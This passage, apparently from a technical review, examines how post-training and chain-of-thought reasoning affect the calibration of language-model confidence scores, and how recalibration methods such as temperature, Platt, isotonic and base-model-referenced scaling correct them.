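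Ma and colleagues use PCE to show that overconfidence nevertheless increased. Their formula for PCE omits some of the terms in ECE, so PCE should never exceed ECE, but many of their reported values do. The values would make sense if PCE were averaged over only the answers in overconfident bins. In that case, training left fewer answers in those bins, but with a larger average gap between confidence and accuracy. That would concern anyone who relies on high scores, even though the total error fell. Training lowered AUROC, which measures ranking, for math and raised it for programming.

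### Evidence of little harm, or of improvement

Tao and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They compared base and post-trained Qwen3 models on MMLU-Pro, measuring confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole response. The post-trained models had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC across model sizes. Confidence that the models stated as a number or through words such as "probably" also improved. They tested base models only from the Qwen3 family, so the result may not extend to others.

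Tao and colleagues say this agrees with a 2023 study by Zhu and colleagues. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite the same study as evidence of the opposite, that instruction tuning and synthetic training data are the main causes of miscalibration. The study is therefore weak evidence that post-training improves calibration.

Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, found that post-training harmed calibration less than earlier work had suggested. They sampled ten responses per question from Llama 3.1 70B before and after instruction tuning, and had GPT-4o mini rate how consistent the responses were as answers to the question. They measured confidence in a response by its average consistency with the others, so differences in style had little effect. They then compared that confidence with how consistent the response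 was with the reference answer.

The earlier result comes from *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), which measured the token probabilities of Llama 2 70B. Wang and Holmes report that expected calibration error (ECE) increased by 0.1 to 0.2 on three datasets in that paper. With their own measure, the increase was much smaller on every dataset except TruthfulQA. Tuning also did not make confidence less useful for ranking questions. When the model answered only the questions on which its samples agreed most, its results were about the same as before tuning, or better.

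The effect of post-training on calibration also depends on the starting model and the training stages. *SuperHF* (2023) measured calibration error on MMLU as the mean squared distance between the calibration curve and the diagonal. Starting from the base model of the first version of LLaMA, RLHF slightly reduced this error, from 0.021 to 0.016. RLHF made calibration worse when it started from an instruction-tuned model. An alternative that replaces reinforcement learning with repeated rounds of supervised training improved calibration from both starting points.

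*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) measured confidence on TriviaQA by answer frequency over ten samples. A GLM model trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had an ECE of 0.120, compared with 0.146 for its base model. Reinforcement learning alone raised ECE by 0.042 in one model, and fine-tuning alone raised it by 0.015 and 0.073 in two others. The models and their training data differ, so the comparison can't show that combining the stages protects calibration. Most of the changes that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found for option letters were much larger.

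### Do different tests explain the conflict?

The studies differ in what they count as confidence, and this accounts for a good part of their disagreement.

| Study | Task | Confidence score | ECE after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Multiple choice | Option probabilities | Higher |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Multiple choice | Option probabilities | Higher in all six pairs |
| Tao and colleagues | Multiple choice with brief reasoning | Geometric mean over the response | Lower |
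| Ma and colleagues | Math with reasoning | Token probabilities over the response | Lower |
| Wang and Holmes | Short open questions | Agreement in meaning | Slightly higher in most tests |

For open questions, post-training can raise the probability of one wording without raising the probability of the answer it expresses. Suppose a base model writes "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "Lyon" with 0.1, and a tuned model writes "It's Paris" with 0.9 and "Lyon" with 0.1. The highest sequence likelihood rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so a token-based score would show a large increase in confidence. A meaning-based score would show no increase, because both models answer Paris 90% of the time.

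But wording can't be the whole explanation. An option letter has only one wording, and its probability still became more extreme in all six of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' pairs. Nakkiran and colleagues grouped answers by meaning and still found many post-trained models overconfident. The choice of model may matter as much as the measure. Llama 3.1 70B, which Wang and Holmes tested, had the smallest increase among the six pairs, 0.05 compared with 0.36 for Gemma 3 4B. Wang and Holmes's comparison with *Just Ask for Calibration* changes both the measure and the generation of Llama, so it can't separate the effects of the two.

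The results conflict most sharply for Qwen3, which looks worse calibrated after post-training in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' test and better calibrated in Tao and colleagues'. One reason may be that the geometric mean of token probabilities over a whole response depends mostly on how predictable the text is. If that mean is 0.9 both before and after post-training, and post-training raises accuracy from 40% to 60%, ECE falls from 0.5 to 0.3 with no change in confidence. Ma and colleagues' results show a similar effect of accuracy.

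The prompt may also have put the base models at a disadvantage. Tao and colleagues asked for brief reasoning, an answer and a stated uncertainty in a fixed format, and excluded responses that broke it. Base models aren't trained to follow such instructions, so the answers that remained may have been unrepresentative. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models also lose their good calibration when they reason before answering. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested base models on single-letter answers with no reasoning, where theory predicts that they are best calibrated.

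These differences explain why ECE could move in opposite directions, but they don't fully explain the higher AUROC that Tao and colleagues found. AUROC doesn't improve just because more answers are right, so post-training must have made the geometric mean better at separating right answers from wrong ones on this task. It might have done this by making the writing more uniform, which would remove differences in style unrelated to correctness.

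The two teams' results also differ on their most similar measure, the confidence that models state as a number. After tuning, this stated confidence became worse calibrated in one study and better calibrated in the other. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options of each question, three of which are wrong, while Tao and colleagues asked only about the answer the model had chosen. A tuned model that readily endorses any proposed answer would do badly on the first test, but the second test would not detect this problem.

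## How does step-by-step reasoning change the signals?

When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of its answer depends on that reasoning. Suppose a model works out 17 × 6 by writing "10 × 6 = 60, 7 × 6 = 48, 60 + 48 =". The next number will almost certainly be 108, but 7 × 6 is 42, so the correct answer is 102. A probability of 0.99 for "108" accurately predicts the next number in the text but greatly overstates the chance that the answer is right.

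The probability of an answer $a$ to a question $x$ is an average over all the chains of reasoning $r$ that the model could write:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, r)$$

Suppose the model writes 42 in 80% of chains and 48 in the other 20%, and then adds correctly with a probability of 0.99. The final answer has a probability of 0.99 in either case, but only about 79% of sampled chains end in 102. The model's uncertainty now appears at the earlier step, where "48" had a probability of 0.2. A program can look for it in the probabilities at that step, or sample several chains and compare their answers.

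*CALIBER* distinguishes between confidence before and after reasoning. The first estimates how likely the model is to solve the question, and the second estimates how likely its particular answer is to be correct. The probability of the answer's tokens measures neither, because it is conditional on every step in the reasoning chain, including any wrong ones.

### Hiding the answer in the chain

Welch, Konuk and Smith studied this effect in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), using models that answer questions about images. They used the prediction rejection ratio to measure how well each score ranked right answers above wrong ones. The ratio is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL 8B on MathVista, a set of math problems with images. Agreement is the frequency of the most common answer among ten samples.

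| Model | Accuracy | Ratio, answer likelihood | Ratio, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, answering directly | 63.6% | 0.432 | 0.345 |
| Instruction-tuned, told to reason first | 70.4% | 0.219 | 0.684 |
| Reasoning model | 80.3% | 0.011 | 0.767 |

The answer's likelihood became a worse guide as accuracy rose, while agreement became a better one. Likelihood also became a worse guide on the other three datasets, but agreement did not always become a better one. On photographs of pets, where reasoning didn't raise accuracy, the ratio for agreement fell from 0.525 to 0.264 when the instruction-tuned model reasoned first.

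To test the cause, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 questions on which the reasoning chain mentioned the final answer, masked every mention and recomputed the likelihood of the same answer. The ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the model's 0.498 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Much of the lost ranking quality therefore came from the model repeating an answer already in its text. The test was less clear on MathVista, where masking random tokens also did substantial damage.

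Confidence rose at nearly the same rate for right and wrong answers as the chain of reasoning progressed. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that reasoning raised the confidence of text-only models more when they were wrong, possibly because wrong answers start with lower confidence and so have more room to rise. Confidence that models state in words or numbers can behave similarly. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that calibration error grew with longer reasoning on questions that models got wrong at every depth of reasoning.

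### Answer tokens or the whole response?

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, compared several ways to score an answer that follows a chain of reasoning. They tested five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models. The questions came from GSM8K, SVAMP (a set of simple word problems) and GSMHard (GSM8K problems with the numbers replaced by larger ones).

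Four of the scores need only the probabilities from the original run. They are the arithmetic and geometric means, taken over either the answer tokens or the whole response. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on GSM8K, the arithmetic mean had an ECE of 0.166 over the answer tokens and 0.053 over the whole response. On GSMHard, the ECEs were 0.622 and 0.457, respectively. The table averages the ECEs over the five models and includes three scores that need extra computation.

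| Score | GSM8K | SVAMP | GSMHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tokens, arithmetic mean | 0.158 | 0.135 | 0.494 |
| Whole response, arithmetic mean | 0.094 | 0.068 | 0.418 |
| Whole response, geometric mean | 0.095 | 0.078 | 0.371 |
| P(True), new prompt | 0.113 | 0.104 | 0.337 |
| P(True), original context | 0.096 | 0.095 | 0.402 |
| Dropout | 0.106 | 0.091 | 0.110 |
| *Average accuracy* | *82.9%* | *85.8%* | *48.8%* |

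The answer tokens had probabilities close to 1 whether or not the answer was right. For the reasoning version of Qwen3 8B, the expected calibration error (ECE) of these probabilities equaled the error rate to three decimal places on every dataset, as happens when every answer has a score of about 1. The arithmetic mean of the token probabilities over the whole response had a lower ECE than the answer tokens for all 15 pairs of model and dataset.

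Part of this advantage comes from the numerical size of the scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, the arithmetic mean token probability over the whole response must have averaged roughly 0.8 on both GSM8K and GSMHard, although accuracy fell from 82% to 35%. Tokens in fluent text typically have a probability that happens to be close to the model's accuracy on GSM8K, and this probability hardly changes when the problems get harder. The geometric mean did better on GSMHard for all five models. Ma and colleagues suggest that it picks up occasional improbable steps, but it also reduces overconfidence simply because it is never higher than the arithmetic mean. On GSM8K, where the arithmetic mean already matched Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy well, switching to the geometric mean raised the model's ECE from 0.053 to 0.117.

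The mean over the whole response still contains some information about which answers are right. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, it had a Brier score of 0.131, which is better than the 0.145 that would result from giving every answer a score equal to the model's accuracy.

### How small differences add up

Ma and colleagues plotted the running average of Llama 3.1 8B's token probabilities on GSM8K, separately for responses that ended in right and wrong answers. The two curves started together because many responses open with similar phrases, then rose for right answers and fell for wrong ones. The difference came from many slightly less probable tokens in the wrong responses, not from one obvious mistake.

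A hypothetical example shows why averaging helps. Suppose tokens have an average probability of 0.90 in correct responses and 0.87 in wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both. A single token barely separates the two groups, with an AUROC of about 0.54. Averaging 200 independent token probabilities reduces the standard deviation to 0.014 and raises the AUROC to about 0.93.

Averaging token confidence removes less noise than it would if tokens were independent, because neighboring tokens carry much of the same information. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, found that a small reasoning model's token confidence drifts slowly over long stretches of text.

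### P(True) in the original context

Ma and colleagues also tried asking the P(True) question at the end of the original response instead of in a new prompt. This lets the program reuse the computation stored for the earlier text, which reduced the number of tokens to process by 88% on average.

Calibration was at least as good as with a new prompt in 10 of the 15 cases, but much worse in some of the others. On GSMHard, the ECE rose from 0.333 to 0.465 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.251 to 0.481 for Llama 3.2 3B. This may be partly because P(True) is higher for answers in the assistant's own turn, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found. In the original context, the response that the model judges appears in its own turn, with all the reasoning that led to it.

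### Variation under dropout

Dropout switches off random parts of a neural network. Developers have long used it during training to prevent overfitting, but a program can also apply it when the model answers questions. Ma and colleagues kept each response fixed and ran the model over it several times with different parts switched off. At each answer token, they compared the next-token distributions $p_1, \dots, p_T$ from the $T$ runs:

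$$\text{disagreement} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the distributions and $H$ is entropy. The confidence is 1 minus the disagreement, with negative values set to 0, averaged over the answer tokens. Suppose one run gives "108" a probability of 0.99 and another gives "102" a probability of 0.99. Each run is almost certain, with an entropy of 0.06 nats, but their average is split evenly and has an entropy of 0.69 nats. The disagreement is 0.64 and the confidence 0.36. If both runs favored "108", the confidence would be 1.

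On GSMHard, dropout had the lowest ECE of all the scores for every model. It needs about five extra runs before the estimate settles, and the result depends heavily on the dropout rate, which is the share of the network that is switched off. During tuning on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.159 at a rate of 10% and 0.510 at 15%. Ma and colleagues therefore chose the rate separately for each model and dataset, using 100 questions with known answers. They did not tune the other scores in the table this way.

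Most of the gain on GSMHard seems to come from tuning the dropout rate. A higher rate creates more disagreement and so lowers confidence, which helps on a dataset where most models are usually wrong, but it doesn't necessarily lower confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones. For four of the five models, a constant score equal to the model's accuracy would have had a better (lower) Brier score than dropout. For Llama 3.1 8B, the constant would have scored 0.228, while dropout scored 0.252. The method also holds the chain of reasoning fixed, so it cannot measure how often a different chain would have led to a different answer.

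### Do all reasoning models become polarized?

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, by Müller, Popovič and colleagues, compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from several developers. The models answered 25,316 questions from four multiple-choice sets: MMLU, the harder ARC science questions, a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, and GPQA's graduate-level science questions. The confidence score was the renormalized probability of the option letter, measured after the chain of reasoning for reasoning models.

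Instruction tuning pushed the probabilities toward the extremes in most model families, but not in Mistral's. Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral gave nearly all the probability to one letter. The probabilities stayed more spread out in Qwen3 and in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its chains of reasoning), and calibration was at least about as good as in the base models.

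Müller and colleagues connect this to how the models reason. They report that gpt-oss and Magistral settle on one option early in the chain, while the other two families weigh several options and express doubt in the text, which makes their chains much longer. They suggest that the difference comes from training, for example from the rewards or example chains that developers used.

This explanation remains a hypothesis. The developers have not disclosed their full training methods, and the researchers couldn't change one stage of training while keeping the rest the same. The models also differ in architecture, size and data. The comparison included no base or instruction-tuned version of gpt-oss, so it can't show whether training to reason changed that model's probabilities. Magistral often failed to finish its reasoning, so the researchers cut it off at 4,096 tokens and added a sentence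 telling the model to choose a letter. How this affected its probabilities is unknown.

The better results for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 may not extend to other tasks. In Ma and colleagues' tests, a smaller Qwen3 reasoning model gave its answer tokens probabilities close to 100%. The probabilities were nearly as high for a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, although only 32% to 73% of its answers were right, depending on the dataset. Those models wrote out a solution to a math problem before giving a number, and the solution largely determines the number. When a model has just compared four options and must immediately pick a letter, the preceding text may do less to determine the answer.

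### Discarding weak chains

Some methods use token probabilities to choose among chains of reasoning without turning them into the probability of a correct answer. The best-known is DeepConf, from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*. It samples many chains for one question, discards the ones with low confidence and takes a vote among the rest. Its token confidence is the average negative log-probability of the $k$ most probable tokens at position $t$:

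$$C_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln p_t^{(j)}$$

Confidence is high when one token dominates, because the other tokens' tiny probabilities raise the score. With $k = 3$, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a confidence of 3.1, and probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.1.

DeepConf averages this value over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and can use the lowest average as the score for the chain. An average over the whole chain could hide a local drop. If confidence is 10 in one window and 15 in the rest of a 20,000-token chain, the overall average is still 14.5, but the lowest window average is 10. Another version of the score uses only the last 2,048 tokens.

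To save computation, a program can stop a chain as soon as a window's score falls below a threshold. DeepConf sets this threshold separately for each question, by finishing 16 chains and finding the score that the top 10% of them exceed, or the top 90% in a more cautious version. Only the order of the scores matters for this step, so if every score doubled, the threshold would double too and the program would stop the same chains. The scores need to be higher, on average, for the better chains of the same question, but they don't need to be comparable between questions.

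With 512 finished reasoning chains per question, gpt-oss-120b scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME by ordinary majority vote and 99.9% when the vote counted only the 10% of chains with the most confident endings. On HMMT, another math competition, the same filter lowered its score from 92.9% to 88.9%. Each competition has 30 problems, so each change amounts to about one problem. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to chains that are confident but wrong, which a confidence threshold cannot remove.

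Stopping chains early with the stricter threshold saved 44% to 85% of the tokens across three models and four competitions. Accuracy rose or stayed the same in nine of the 12 cases and fell by less than one point in the other three. However, the program also stopped sampling once 95% of the weighted vote agreed, while the majority vote always used all 512 chains. Some of the saving therefore came from sampling fewer chains on easy questions, which doesn't require token probabilities.

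Mallappa tested whether the lowest window adds anything to a simpler signal, chain length. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote 16 chains for each of 500 math problems, from GSM8K and MATH500, a set of competition problems. The table gives the AUROC for ranking correct chains above incorrect ones within the same problem.

| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
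| Length, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window, after removing the effect of length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Once length was accounted for, a chain's lowest-confidence window was no better than guessing at telling right chains from wrong ones. Wrong chains tend to be longer, and a longer chain has more windows, so its minimum tends to be lower by chance. Local drops in confidence also have harmless causes. Confidence fell sharply at words such as "Wait", where the model goes back over its work, and recovered within about 50 tokens. These dips had the same shape in right and wrong chains, although wrong chains contained somewhat more of them.

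Stopping chains by confidence was no better than sampling fewer of them. With half the full compute on MATH500, a vote among fewer chains was 90.0% accurate, compared with 88.4% for the best stopping rule. Mallappa warns that this doesn't show that DeepConf fails for the larger models and harder problems it was designed for. Many of the small model's chains were also shorter than 2,048 tokens, so they had only one window and a local drop in confidence couldn't be detected.

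## How can miscalibrated scores be corrected without retraining the model?

Developers can correct a model's confidence scores after training without changing its weights. The usual method, recalibration, uses answers already known to be right or wrong to fit a function that maps scores to accuracy, then applies that function to new answers. Other methods use the base model as a reference or change the prompt. All of these methods aim to give each answer a better probability, whereas conformal prediction guarantees how often a set of answers contains the correct one.

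### Three ways to map a score

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number $T$. To choose it, a program minimizes the log loss on $N$ questions with known answers $y_i$:

$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_T(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $p_T$ is the softmax probability at temperature $T$, computed from the logits $z$. With two options, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds. A confidence of 0.98, or odds of 49 to 1, becomes 0.875, or odds of 7 to 1. Odds above 1 stay above 1, so the preferred option and the accuracy don't change. If every answer had a score of 0.98 and 87.5% were right, the log loss would be lowest at a temperature of 2.

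The best temperature is easy to find because the loss, as a function of $1/T$, has only one minimum. There, the average logit of the correct answers equals the average logit that the softened probabilities predict:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_{y_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_k p_T(k \mid x_i)\, z_k$$

This single equation corrects only one average. Temperature scaling assumes the gaps between logits are too large or too small by the same factor on every question. With $K$ options, it can't lower the top option's probability below $1/K$, even if the model is right less often than that.

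Platt scaling applies an S-shaped curve to a score $s$, such as the log-odds of P(True):

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}}$$

The program again fits $a$ and $b$ by minimizing log loss, with right answers labeled 1 and wrong answers labeled 0. When the input is the score's log-odds, setting $b = 0$ and $a = 1/T$ gives temperature scaling for two options. The shift $b$ can correct scores that are too high across the whole range. For example, a score of 0.98 has log-odds of 3.89, and $a = 0.5$ with $b = -1$ lowers it to 0.72. The method assumes that the log-odds of being right rise linearly with the input.

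Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy never falls as the score rises. It looks for the function $f$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(y_i - f(c_i)\bigr)^2 \quad \text{subject to } f(c_i) \le f(c_j) \text{ whenever } c_i \le c_j$$

where $y_i$ is now 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program sorts the answers by score and merges neighboring groups whenever accuracy falls from one to the next. Suppose five answers have scores of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, and all but the first and third are right. The second and third are out of order, so they merge into a group with an accuracy of 0.5. The fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The method can follow a curve of almost any rising shape, but with little data it also follows chance. Here it makes 0.95 a certainty on the evidence of two right answers.

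*When Models Know When They Do Not Know Calibration, Cascading, and Cleaning* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies Platt scaling, which uses an S-shaped curve to convert scores to probabilities, to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.183 to 0.090 on new MMLU questions and from 0.190 to 0.091 on the questions used for fitting. Overfitting would have made the error higher on the new questions, so it doesn't explain the remaining error. More likely, the S-shaped curve doesn't match how this model's accuracy rises with its score.

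### What a function of the score cannot fix

If a right answer and a wrong answer have the same score, any function of that score will give both the same new score. A rising function never reverses the order of the answers, so AUROC can change only where the function creates ties. Temperature scaling is a slight exception when there are more than two options, because it uses all the logits, not just the top one. Suppose one question's top option has 0.60 and the other three share the rest equally, while another question's top option has 0.55 and its rivals have 0.43, 0.01 and 0.01. At a temperature of 2, the top probabilities become 0.41 and 0.46, so the questions swap places. Such swaps are a side effect, since the temperature is not fitted to improve the ranking.

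Recalibration can reach a low ECE by discarding most of the signal. Ma and colleagues applied Platt scaling to P(True) for the small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On GSM8K, ECE fell from 0.315 to 0.016, with fitted values of $a$ = 0.054 and $b$ = 0.46. If the inputs were log-odds, the correction mapped a P(True) of 0.9 to 0.64 and a P(True) of 0.999 to 0.70. The model was right 65% of the time, so the corrected scores contain little information beyond its overall accuracy. For Qwen3 4B Instruct on SVAMP, the fitted $a$ was negative, so the correction gave slightly lower confidence to answers with a higher P(True).

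A single function of the score also can't correct errors that vary with the kind of question. In the earlier example from Manggala and colleagues, a score of 0.8 is too high for geography questions and too low for politics questions, so the function would have to both lower and raise it. They instead fit a separate function for each group of similar questions and answers. A small language model turns each question-answer pair into a list of numbers, and a program groups pairs with similar lists. Within each group, the method sorts the scores into bins and replaces each score with the accuracy of the answers in its bin.

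Binning scores separately within each group needs much more data. With a minimum of 50 answers per bin, four bins in each of eight groups require 1,600 labeled answers. A second version needs fewer because it first fits a smooth curve that shares information across groups, then forms the bins. Manggala and colleagues report that their methods improved calibration within groups by about 10 to 40%.

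### How much data, and from where?

Ma and colleagues tested the three standard methods on math problems. They applied temperature scaling to the answer-token probabilities, Platt scaling to P(True), and isotonic regression to both. The table gives the ECE, averaged over their five models.

| Score and correction | GSM8K | SVAMP | GSMHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tokens, uncorrected | 0.158 | 0.135 | 0.494 |
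| Answer tokens, temperature scaling | 0.066 | 0.051 | 0.108 |
| Answer tokens, isotonic regression | 0.035 | 0.022 | 0.054 |
| P(True), uncorrected | 0.113 | 0.104 | 0.337 |
| P(True), Platt scaling | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.074 |
| P(True), isotonic regression | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.059 |

The answer-token probabilities were very poorly calibrated before correction, but isotonic regression made them about as well calibrated as P(True). A low ECE after recalibration is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the original score. Correction can also make calibration worse. For Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, isotonic regression raised the ECE of P(True) from 0.055 to 0.076.

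Fifty labeled examples were enough to substantially improve the answer-token scores of Llama 3.1 8B on all three datasets, though a stable result took more examples on the two easier datasets than on GSMHard. Ma and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of errors in the sample. Given the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, 50 random examples contain about 32 errors on GSMHard and 9 on GSM8K. Having too few errors is a bigger problem for stronger models. The Qwen3 8B reasoning model is right on 95.8% of GSM8K problems, so about one in eight random samples of 50 would contain no errors. Isotonic regression would then map every score to 1.

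Ma and colleagues suggest choosing more examples that the model gets wrong. The fitting procedure would then have to give these examples less weight, or the corrected scores would be too low for ordinary questions.

A correction function fitted on one dataset or model can worsen calibration on another. Ma and colleagues fitted corrections for the answer tokens of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B Instruct, then applied them unchanged elsewhere. The table shows how much ECE rose or fell compared with no correction.

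| Fitted on | Applied to | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | −0.209 | −0.083 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | +0.189 | +0.213 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | −0.034 | −0.054 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | +0.242 | −0.011 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | −0.003 | −0.002 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | +0.458 | +0.658 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | −0.185 | −0.003 |
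| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | −0.527 | −0.318 |

The two directions give different results because the scores are so close to 1. Suppose every answer has a score of 1, on an easy dataset with 82% accuracy and on a hard one with 35%. A correction fitted on either dataset can then only map a score of 1 to that dataset's accuracy. Applying the easy dataset's correction to the hard dataset lowers the score to 0.82, which reduces the error only from 0.65 to 0.47. Applying the hard dataset's correction to the easy dataset lowers the score to 0.35, which raises the error from 0.18 to 0.47. Llama's actual ECE on GSMHard fell from 0.62 to about 0.41 with the isotonic function from GSM8K, compared with 0.06 for a function fitted on GSMHard itself.

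Some of the improvements in the table are also less meaningful than they seem. The temperature for Qwen on GSM8K was 3.9, about twice the 1.8 that suited Llama. Applying it to Llama raised the ECE to 0.824, which is exactly Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, so the corrected confidence must have been close to 0 for every answer. On GSMHard, an even higher temperature from Qwen lowered Llama's ECE to about 0.30. But Llama's accuracy there is 0.35, so a confidence close to 0 would have nearly the same ECE. The transfer seems to have replaced extreme overconfidence with underconfidence, which gives a lower ECE when most answers are wrong.

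### A temperature for each token

Adaptive temperature scaling is meant to provide one correction that works across tasks. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) add a small network that uses the language model's last internal activations to predict a separate temperature for each token. They argue that a single temperature fits ordinary text badly because only a small part of the text consists of tokens that carry facts or answers. The correction doesn't change which token is most probable at any position, because all the logits at that position share one temperature.

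They trained the added network on general instructions with responses written by GPT-4, and used the following loss for a token $y$ and a vocabulary $V$:

$$\ell = \begin{cases} -(1-\alpha)\,\ln p(y) & \text{if the model's top token is } y \\[4pt] -\dfrac{\alpha}{|V|}\displaystyle\sum_{v \in V} \ln p(v) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The loss rewards a high probability for the top token when that token matches the text, and an even spread of probability over the whole vocabulary when it doesn't. Suppose the top token matches 80% of the time in some context. If the probabilities could take any value, the best probability for that token would be about 0.80 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.73 at $\alpha = 0.6$. A higher $\alpha$ therefore makes the corrected model more cautious.

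The table gives the ECE, averaged over chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Qwen 7B.

| Correction | MMLU | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.222 | 0.214 | 0.454 |
| One temperature | 0.179 | 0.174 | 0.416 |
| One temperature per token | 0.089 | 0.128 | 0.185 |

The comparison somewhat favors the adaptive method, because the single temperature also came from the instruction data and not from labeled questions like those in the test. Much of the gain came from the new loss rather than from varying the temperature. For Llama 2 7B on MMLU, one temperature gave an ECE of 0.270, per-token temperatures with ordinary log loss gave 0.226, and the new loss reduced it to 0.125. The researchers chose $\alpha = 0.5$ after seeing that 0.6 helped on MMLU but began to hurt on TriviaQA, so the method relied on some labeled test questions.

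The gains were also uneven. ECE fell only from 0.272 to 0.254 for Qwen 7B on TriviaQA. For Llama 2 13B on the same dataset, a single temperature had almost the same ECE as the adaptive method and a better Brier score. These models date from 2023, and the training target is agreement with GPT-4's wording, which is only indirectly related to whether an answer is true.

### The base model as a reference

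Base models are often well calibrated, so a program can use one to correct its post-trained version without any labeled answers. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, run both models on the same unlabeled multiple-choice questions. They look for the temperature that brings the post-trained model's option probabilities closest to the base model's probabilities $p^{\text{base}}$:

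$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0}\; \sum_{i \in A} \sum_{k} p^{\text{base}}_{k}(x_i) \,\ln \frac{p^{\text{base}}_{k}(x_i)}{p_{T,k}(x_i)}$$

The method is called disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA) because the set $A$ contains only the questions on which both models choose the same option. On the other questions, the base model's confidence applies to a different answer. Suppose the base model gives option A a probability of 0.9, and the post-trained model chooses B. To match the base model, B's probability would have to be at most 0.1, but no temperature can lower the probability of a model's top option below an equal share. Fitting the temperature on these questions therefore pushes it higher, which makes the post-trained model underconfident on every question.

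Luo and colleagues state that the best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the post-trained model's choice less than an equal share. This is right for two options but too strong for more. If the post-trained model is almost evenly split between A and B, and the base model prefers B, a finite temperature can still match the two distributions better than a flat one. The exact condition comes from Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, the work of a separate team. The best temperature is finite if the options that the base model favors have, on average, higher post-trained logits than the options as a whole:

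$$\sum_{i}\Bigl(\sum_k p^{\text{base}}_k(x_i)\, z_k(x_i) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k(x_i)\Bigr) > 0$$

DACA reduced the average ECE across four post-trained models from 0.173 to 0.086, using a separate temperature for each MMLU subject. Temperature scaling with labeled answers reached 0.088. DACA probably did as well without labels because there were few validation questions per subject. A full set of base-model probabilities also contains more information per question than one correct letter.

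The base model can be different from the one the post-trained model was made from. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams, DACA reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 0.212 to 0.070 with the base version of Gemma 3 12B as the reference. With two smaller base models, the ECE fell to 0.078 and 0.080.

Luo, Wang and colleagues corrected the scores of three versions of Llama 3.1 8B on MedMCQA. The versions came from successive stages of post-training, so the test is also relevant to how post-training affects the scores.

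| Training stages | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| Added DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 | 0.282 | 0.212 |
| Added rewards for correct answers | 0.252 | 0.060 | 0.282 | 0.212 |

DPO caused most of the extra miscalibration, but after correction the three versions had almost the same Brier score. In this case, preference training seems to have changed the scale of the scores without damaging the information in them, much as Kadavath and colleagues found for their model.

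Dropping every disagreement wastes a lot of data. In the models that Luo, Lin and colleagues examined, the base and post-trained versions disagreed on a median of 28.9% of MedMCQA questions and 46.7% of the math word problems in MathQA. When the researchers put disagreement questions back into the fit, ECE improved until about half of them were included and then got worse. Their method, SupportCal, keeps all of them but gives each a weight between 0 and 1. It divides the base model's probability for the post-trained model's choice by its probability for its own choice, then multiplies the result by the average of the same ratio in a few other base models. If the base model gives its own choice 0.5 and the post-trained model's choice 0.4, and the other base models have an average ratio of 0.7, the weight is (0.4 / 0.5) × 0.7 = 0.56.

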